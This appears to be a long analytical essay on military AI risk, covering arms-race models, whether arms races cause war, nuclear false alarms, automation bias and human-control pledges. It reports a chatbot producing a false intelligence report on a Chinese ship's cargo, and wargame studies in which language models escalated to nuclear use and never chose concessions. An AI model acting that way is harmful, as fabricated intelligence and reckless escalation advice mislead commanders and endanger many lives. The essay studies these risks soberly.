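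Scharre doesn't think the absence of an arms race makes the world safe. He prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations where one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much. Military AI could leave everyone worse off in the same way, even if states spend only 1 per cent of their military budgets on it.

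Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose *The Most Dangerous Fiction* Rendall and colleagues cite, has a different objection. He finds little evidence that China's government is racing towards AI that would give it decisive power, and he thinks American talk of a race helps to create one. In his account, when American officials announce that they must win, Chinese officials read this as a plan to dominate them and fund a larger programme, which the Americans then cite as proof that they were right. Proposals for cooperation begin to sound naive. Rendall and colleagues give an example of American race talk from 2024, when a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build human-level AI.

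This is plausible but hard to test. Chinese officials respond to what the United States does as well as to what its leaders say, and US limits on chip exports to China would probably alarm them even if nobody in Washington used the word "race". The objection is also less reassuring than it first appears, because if talk can start a race, the fact that China wasn't racing in 2025 is only weak evidence that it won't be racing in 2030.

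### How a race could lower safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of why competitors might take risks that none of them wants. They were thinking of teams trying to build the first transformative AI, but people often apply the reasoning to states. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model.

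Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

If the project ends safely, the winner receives 1 and the losers receive 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. A disaster gives everyone 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

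Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *d*. The leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a level just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is the better choice when

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

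A leader whose safety level is above *d*/*e* therefore loses. If *d*/*e* is less than 1, the leader chooses exactly that level of safety, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*. If the ratio is 1 or more, it chooses full safety. With a gap (*d*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. The risk rises to 80 per cent if either the gap halves to 0.1 or the enmity doubles to 1.

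Extra rivals matter because they tend to narrow the gap between the two leading teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With enmity at its maximum, the average risk rises from about 67 per cent with two teams to about 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that risk increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which is a problem for anyone who recommends openness between rival armies as a remedy.

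The percentages have no meaning outside the model, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability in these units. The direction of the result also depends on several assumptions. In the model, more safety always means less speed, a single contest decides who gets the prize, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. The competitors also cannot inspect one another, make deals or punish cheating.

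Some of these assumptions fit armed forces badly. An unreliable weapon often harms its owner first, which gives the owner a selfish reason to test it. Armies also compete repeatedly, not just once. The model in *To regulate or not* (2019) has many rounds of development, in which careless developers move faster and save the cost of precautions but bear the risk themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover the carelessness, which leaves the developer with nothing from the market. Suppose two developers share the benefits of a round in proportion to their speed. If carelessness makes one of them 1.5 times as fast, its share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If skipping precautions saves only time, a one-in-six chance of discovery is enough to cancel that gain. Inspectors and accident reports make discovery more likely,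 so they can change the outcome even when the rivals still dislike each other.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to competition roughly as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This fits Scharre's worry about an army that feels it must catch up. But the participants had no generals, test agencies or legislature to object to their choices, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is.

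### Do arms races lead to war?

Even proof that states are racing would be little evidence of a risk of mass destruction unless arms races make wars more likely. Political scientists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by testing whether disputes between states turn into war more often after both sides have been arming.

Wallace's 1979 article examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that those preceded by arms races led to war far more often than the others. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) examined 86 disputes up to 1970 and found a much smaller difference.

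| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the disagreement is about how to count cases. Wallace split large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 cases. Diehl merged the related pairs. He also required both countries to have raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years, because Wallace's index could give a high score when only one side was arming. Diehl's figures are more believable, but they rest on 12 disputes, three of which ended in war. If one of those wars had not happened, the share ending in war would have been 17 per cent instead of 25.

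Susan Sample re-examined the dispute in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and in later work. She found that before 1945, major powers were more likely to go to war with each other when both were building up their arms. The link faded after 1945, and nuclear weapons are one possible reason.

All these comparisons start with disputes that had already broken out, so they leave out any dispute that an arms build-up prevented. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to correct for this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). They started with pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993, identified the arms races among them, and looked at what followed. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have militarised disputes and more likely to go to war. This is better evidence than Wallace's, because the sample could include arms races that kept the peace.

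The wider difficulty is that hostility may cause both the arms race and the war. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of countries, 200 are hostile and 800 are calmer. Of these, 150 hostile pairs and 100 calmer pairs are in arms races. A fifth of the hostile pairs and 1 per cent of the calmer pairs go to war, and these rates are the same with or without an arms race. This produces 31 wars among the 250 pairs in arms races, or about 12 per cent, and 17 among the other 750, or about 2 per cent. Arms races appear to make war about five times as likely, although they have no effect in this example.

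Comparing only pairs of rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did, removes part of the problem, but some rivals are more hostile than others. On the other hand, if an arms race makes two countries more hostile, and that hostility leads to war, a researcher who adjusts for hostility will underestimate the harm the race did. So the evidence supports the claim that arms races between rivals are a warning sign and probably add something to the danger, but it falls far short of showing that a race usually ends in war.

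Applying these findings to AI requires a further inference, because the researchers measured whole military budgets. AI would be a small part of the American budget even if Congress granted everything the Pentagon wants. A 42 per cent rise in total spending resembles the build-ups in their data far more than AI purchases do, and this would be true even if none of the money went on software.

### The Cold War as a counterexample

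The United States and the Soviet Union ran an arms race for four decades and never fought each other directly, so arms races do not inevitably end in war between the racers. That record is much weaker evidence that arms races are safe. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent, the two countries would still have had about a 64 per cent chance of avoiding one for 45 years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore evidence against the higher figure but hardly any against the lower one. The wars the two powers backed in Korea and Vietnam also killed millions.

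Cold War rivals could also tolerate falling behind in warhead numbers, because once both had a secure second-strike capability, extra warheads did little to change who would survive a war. States in an AI race may not be able to tolerate falling behind, and would not if one side came to believe that AI could find the other's missile submarines.

People who cite the Cold War as a reason for calm are citing an arms race that governments worked hard to restrain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how both sides added larger weapons, more warheads per missile and better defences until the instability led them to negotiate. The resulting treaties limited missile defences, abolished a class of missiles and cut warhead numbers.

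### Whether states can hold back

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that those methods will transfer easily. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what a neural network will do, or whether a drone under human control today will be autonomous after a software update. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology can change in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

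States can agree to a ban without inspections, but the record isn't encouraging. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) offer the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as proof that fear of a technology can produce a global rule. The convention did establish that biological weapons are unacceptable, and most countries seem to have obeyed it. But it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years. Military AI is even harder to ban, because armed forces see far more use for it than they did for biological weapons.

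Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the forum decides by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In late 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Kritski and Almeida report that Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for a ban on "killer robots" in mid-2026, and that there was still no global control on such weapons. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the podcast, Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong. The vote shows wide support for limits, but states that don't build these weapons can't restrain the states that do just by supporting a resolution.

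The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has a similar weakness. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The call may improve practices at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States and China, whose rivalry the first premise is about, did not sign it.

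American and Chinese officials discussed AI in May 2026, and in September Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Kritski and Almeida nonetheless judge that neither Washington nor Beijing is prepared to slow down, because each expects that its own restraint would help the other. The talks are evidence that both governments see a danger, but weaker evidence that either will make concessions.

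The most realistic agreements may concern behaviour that outsiders can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and neither had to reveal how its ships worked. Scharre worries about American and Chinese drones colliding in the South China Sea or near Taiwan. If the two countries agreed on a minimum distance between their drones, each could check by radar that the other was keeping to it, whatever software the drones were running.

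## False alarms, faulty intelligence and human control of nuclear launch

The argument's second premise is that the race puts AI into roles where its failure can start a war. Of these roles, nuclear command worries people most. No nuclear-armed state admits to giving AI the power to launch missiles on its own, and seven of the nine have endorsed human control in some form. The more realistic danger is that a leader orders a launch because of false information that software helped to produce or pass on.

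### From a sensor to a launch order

An error normally has to get past several people before it can launch a missile:

| Step | What could go wrong | Where AI could enter | Who could stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A satellite registers sunlight as a rocket flame | Software that sorts the signals | An operator who compares a different kind of sensor |
| Analysis | An analyst misreads a cargo list or a troop movement | Chatbots and image recognition | A colleague who goes back to the raw data |
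| Warning | Officers report an attack that isn't happening | Programs that merge many sensors into one picture | The officer on duty |
| Advice | The leader sees a short list of bad options | Language models that draft and rank plans | Advisers, or a call to the other capital |
| Decision | The leader believes the warning | Nowhere, if states keep their promises | The leader |
| Transmission | A false order goes out, or a cancellation doesn't arrive | Automatic message routing | Crews who check the codes |

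Specialists who met at the Federation of American Scientists listed eight uses of AI, some of which fit this chain better than others. Situation monitoring covers the first three steps. Decision-making and planning belong to the fourth step, and communications and force direction to the last. Maintenance matters indirectly, because a badly maintained radar can give false readings. Weapons research and the training and supply of forces lie mostly outside the chain. For example, a flawed simulation of an ageing warhead could be expensive, but it won't lead a president to believe that missiles are on their way.

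AI Frontiers says leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which radars detect later, could cut this to under 10 minutes. The campaign group Back from the Brink notes in its *Beginner's Guide to Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a president would have little time even to check whether a warning was accurate. This pressure comes partly from a policy choice. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, both superpowers prepared during the Cold War to "launch on warning", which meant firing their missiles before the enemy's could land and destroy them.

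Whether AI is already part of the chain leading to nuclear launch depends on where that chain begins. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command and control. They added that this could change if AI entered the "decision chain" or gained unauthorised access. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes March 2026 testimony to Congress in which the commander of US nuclear forces said AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret large amounts of data. The testimony doesn't show that AI handles missile warnings. But safeguards on launch do little to correct a false belief that forms earlier, at the sensor stage.

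### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

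Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

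All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship, but only two of them mentioned the boarding party, and two sources mentioned the aircraft. The evidence supports the outline fairly well, but is weaker on how close the operation came.

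One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raised this to "almost started World War III". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* said such a mistake could have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances, but that this one only wasted resources, since officials caught it.

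The incident shows that an AI error can set off military preparations against a nuclear-armed state, but what would have happened next is conjecture. The boarding party might have met no resistance and found nothing. China might have demanded an apology or seized an American ship in return. If, for illustration, a boarding had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to fighting between the two countries, and such fighting had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming nuclear, the boarding would have carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear war. That would be an appalling risk to take over a chatbot's mistake, but it is far too low to say that such a war almost happened.

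The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such cargo. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but nobody fired a shot. The circumstances in 2026 were worse, because a war was under way nearby and the plan was an armed boarding rather than an agreed inspection. But since people made this kind of mistake long before chatbots, the added risk depends on whether AI makes it more frequent or harder to catch.

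There is some evidence that it does both. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Intelligence veterans told the network that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. US officials said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation. The published accounts don't explain why officials took a second look at the ship report. If a routine required it, the same routine should catch the next error, but if someone just had a bad feeling, the next error may not get a second look.

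The formatting is the most worrying detail. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never "blindly follow" a machine's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true of a leader who knows where the advice came from, but the commanders who sent up the aircraft trusted what looked like any other intelligence report, without ever deciding to trust a chatbot.

### Petrov and the other near misses

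On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very poor, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed none. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

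Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, a fact that accounts of that night often leave out. He was an important safeguard, but if he had reported an attack, senior officers and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the report and decide to respond.

In November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch, but nobody had told the operators, and the warning reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers worked out that the rocket was harmless.

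Back from the Brink counts dozens of publicly known incidents in which the United States came close to a nuclear disaster by mistake, and notes that people caught each error in time. Campaigners cite these incidents to show that the systems fail, while defenders of deterrence can cite them to show that the safeguards work. The incidents support both claims, because each involved a fault and a safeguard that worked.

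The record also puts a loose limit on the danger. If each of 30 independent false alarms had carried a 10 per cent chance of ending in a launch, the chance of avoiding a launch every time would have been about 4 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1 per cent per alarm, it would have been 74 per cent, so the record can't rule that risk out. Even this calculation treats the record as stronger evidence of safety than it is, because a full nuclear war might have left nobody to compile the list. Anyone able to examine the record is therefore more likely to find it clean, whatever the risk was.

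In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, part of the barrier to launch was a person who compared the alarm with a separate sensor and noticed that the two did not match. Military AI could weaken that barrier while appearing to improve the system. Programs that merge data from many sensors into a single picture may hide the mismatch that would have made an officer suspicious. Kimball reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that such merging "may create false confidence" in what leaders see.

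Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that an AI in Petrov's place might have set off a nuclear war. That might have happened if the AI had relied on the satellite alone. A program that also checked the radar and considered how odd a five-missile attack would be might have reached his conclusion faster. But its designers would have had to think of this beforehand. AI Frontiers observes that there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars, so a program can't learn to recognise a real attack from examples the way it can learn to recognise faces or tanks.

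### Why a good alarm can still mislead

Most alarms from even a very reliable warning system will be false, because real attacks are so rare. A system might detect every attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, false alarms are still 100 times as common as attacks, and an officer who assumed that an alarm was a malfunction would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

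If a severe crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same system has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. A sensible officer who would have dismissed the alarm in a quiet month now has good reason to believe it. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. False alarms are most dangerous when states already expect an attack, so anything that makes crises more frequent or more severe also makes faulty sensors more dangerous.

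### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of those events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

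Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test with a military theme, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make an officer more likely to rely on AI too much.

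Neither experiment used officers in a warning centre, who train for years and know the consequences of a mistake, so the percentages shouldn't be used to estimate nuclear risk. But the tendency does appear in real air defence. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

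People also make this error when computers play little part. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after months of Houthi missile attacks. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the crew had mistaken friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles, and doesn't present the case as an AI failure. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews both had too little time and strongly expected an attack, as the staff of a nuclear warning centre would in a crisis.

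### Misleading a leader who keeps all the authority

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that present-day AI could bring about a nuclear war even if it had no power to launch weapons. They say it could do so by magnifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up an escalating crisis and overwhelming leaders with information.

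Too much information is the least obvious danger, since more information sounds like an improvement. But a president with ten minutes to decide can't read 500 reports, so somebody has to choose the five that matter. If a program chooses them, it influences the decision even though the president still makes it, and it may leave out a report that casts doubt on the reported attack. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball raises a related worry about software that offers commanders a menu of responses, which may not include waiting or telephoning the other side. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days, and Kennedy's team had time to drop them.

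False information can also reach a leader without passing through the military. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them.

This argument is more convincing than the one about machines with launch codes, because each part describes something that leaders already do. But nobody has measured the effect in a real nuclear crisis. The closest substitutes are war games, in which language models have often chosen to escalate, but those test the quality of the advice and not what a president would do with it. The argument must also account for presidential advisers who know about the problem and could insist on seeing the raw sensor data, or keep a human duty officer's summary alongside the software's.

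### What nuclear-armed states have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the commitments states had made by July 2026. "In the loop" means a weapon can't engage a target until a person has selected and authorised it. "On the loop" means the weapon will engage unless a person interrupts it.

| State | Latest main statement | What people are to control |
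|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and joint paper, 2022 | Nuclear weapons "at all times", and actions critical to decisions on their use |
| France | Joint paper, 2022, cited again in 2026 | Actions critical to decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
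| China | Statement with the United States, 2024, and white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Supports human control over decisions to use them |

Israel and North Korea are missing from the list.

The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in September 2026, and it was on the agenda again when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained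 this. Catherine Thorbecke reported China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Because only US officials have described the agreement in detail, it is hard to hold either country to it.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which is not binding. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which command systems that use AI stay under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Diplomacy has also regressed in places. The original 2023 draft of an American declaration on responsible military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear use, but Kimball points out that the published version omits it.

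Small differences in wording determine how much these promises cover. The American, British and French formula includes "informing" a decision, so it should apply to software in a warning centre. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself. The US law, passed for the 2025 fiscal year, is narrower still because it protects the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's orders. A president who ordered a launch because of a false report from a chatbot would break neither the law nor the Biden-Xi statement.

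According to AI Frontiers, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered letting a machine make the launch decision. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, holds the authority to launch, and authoritarian rulers rarely give up such power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. This is only modest evidence, since a government is unlikely to publicise its most secret projects, but the argument about motive is good. Deliberately giving a machine authority to launch looks unlikely in ordinary conditions. The main exception would be a state that automated its retaliation because it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack.

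### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Humans were in the loop at every stage of the Chinese ship incident, from asking the chatbot the question to circulating its answer and preparing the boarding. Keeping a human in the loop ensures that a person makes the decision, but not that they have the time, information or independence to make it well.

People who can check intelligence well may also be scarce. Shanahan described military targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades, and recalled that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Together, these remarks suggest that armed forces are adding software faster than they are training people to question its output.

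Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and proposes adding "firebreaks." Warning software would have no physical connection to launch systems, and no AI would select targets for nuclear weapons. States would report regularly on the AI they use, and independent auditors would check their practices. The physical separation would stop a software fault from launching a missile directly, which matters more as the Pentagon links its nuclear and conventional communications. But it would not stop an officer from relaying a false report to a president.

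Delay is a better defence against that kind of error. One specialist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness can calm a nuclear crisis by giving diplomats and other human channels time to work. The Pentagon's AI-first strategy aims for speed, which can be an advantage in conventional war. The two aims need not conflict, because a commander who has to shoot down a drone may need an answer in seconds, while a president whose submarines would survive an attack can wait.

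### How AI could reduce error

The case for AI in warning systems is that people and old machines make mistakes too. Software that monitors equipment might have found the faulty chip of 1980 before it produced a false alarm. A program trained on years of satellite images might recognise sunlight on clouds. The Federation of American Scientists' specialists thought AI could improve the processing of surveillance data, though using it to combine early-warning signals might increase the risk of accident. The federation itself suggests prioritising uses such as maintenance, verifying agreements and finding weaknesses that hackers could exploit, while keeping the same tools from spreading into more sensitive decisions.

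AI could also provide a second opinion. A separate program might have traced the ship report's claim about the cargo back to its source and alerted a supervisor that no document supported it. This works only if the checker is independent. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar text, may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then reassure people without giving them new evidence.

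AI could reduce the number of false alarms and still increase the danger, because people may come to trust the alarms that remain. Suppose that, without AI, a serious false alarm occurs every two years and one in 1,000 ends in a launch. The yearly risk is 0.05 per cent. If AI halves the number of alarms and officers remain as careful as before, the risk falls to 0.025 per cent. But if officers question the alarms less, so that three in 1,000 end in a launch, it rises to 0.075 per cent. Armed forces could measure part of this effect by including false alarms in exercises, with and without the software, and recording how many the officers catch.

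## Whether AI advice and machine-speed combat escalate a crisis

A leader with accurate information can still get bad advice about what to do with it. Since 2023, several teams have tested how readily large language models use force when put in charge of imaginary countries, and some results have made alarming headlines. Automated weapons could also respond to each other so quickly that a skirmish becomes a war before anyone can stop it. In either case, AI could lead to a large war in a crisis that people might otherwise have settled.

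### The King's College London games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One country had more warheads and better technology. The other had a larger army and a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable. Payne loosely based the countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

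The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals, a threat to the regime's survival and a fear that the rival was about to strike first. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

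The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave them descriptions of the actions but not the numbers he used to rank them. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it one to three steps up the ranking, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

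| Model | Wins against the other models | Games at or above "limited nuclear use" | Games at or above "strategic nuclear threat" | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure. Without a deadline, it lost every game against the other models and reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and act very differently in another. He acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

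Three moves reached all-out nuclear war, all in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a lower nuclear step. No model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. After 268 nuclear moves, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports of the study focused on one figure, 95 per cent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave it as the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gave it for both nuclear strikes and "nuclear signalling", meaning alerts, threats and demonstrations.

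Both versions come from the paper. Payne writes in one place that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and in another that tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, occurred in 95 per cent. But he counts every action ranked at or above "limited nuclear use" as tactical use, and two of those actions are threats. One is targeting the enemy's major cities and demanding surrender, and the other is preparing a strategic strike and giving a last warning. A game could therefore count as one with tactical nuclear use even if no nuclear weapon went off.

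This probably doesn't change the result much. Payne mentions only three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those threats came in three separate games, and no state used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, 17 of the 21 games (81 per cent) would still have included actual nuclear use.

The share of games with nuclear use is a different measure from the share of moves. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 moves in total. Payne's tables imply that only about 4 to 11 per cent of all moves were at or above "limited nuclear use". If each move independently had a 5 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 80 per cent of games would include at least one such move. A low rate per move can therefore produce an alarming share of games. It could also matter in a real crisis if leaders consulted a model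 repeatedly.

### Earlier experiments and newer models

Language models had already escalated in earlier games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by giving them control of eight imaginary countries, with no human oversight. The games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One of the five, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, would not be a sensible choice for a defence ministry.

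In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts, later increased to 214, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have been more reluctant than models to use nuclear weapons.

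A smaller comparison had the opposite result. In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute gave a Taiwan crisis to a human team and an AI team, each playing the US National Security Council. According to the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team escalated while the AI team played defensively. One game is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that language models are always more aggressive than people.

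The largest test of newer models comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

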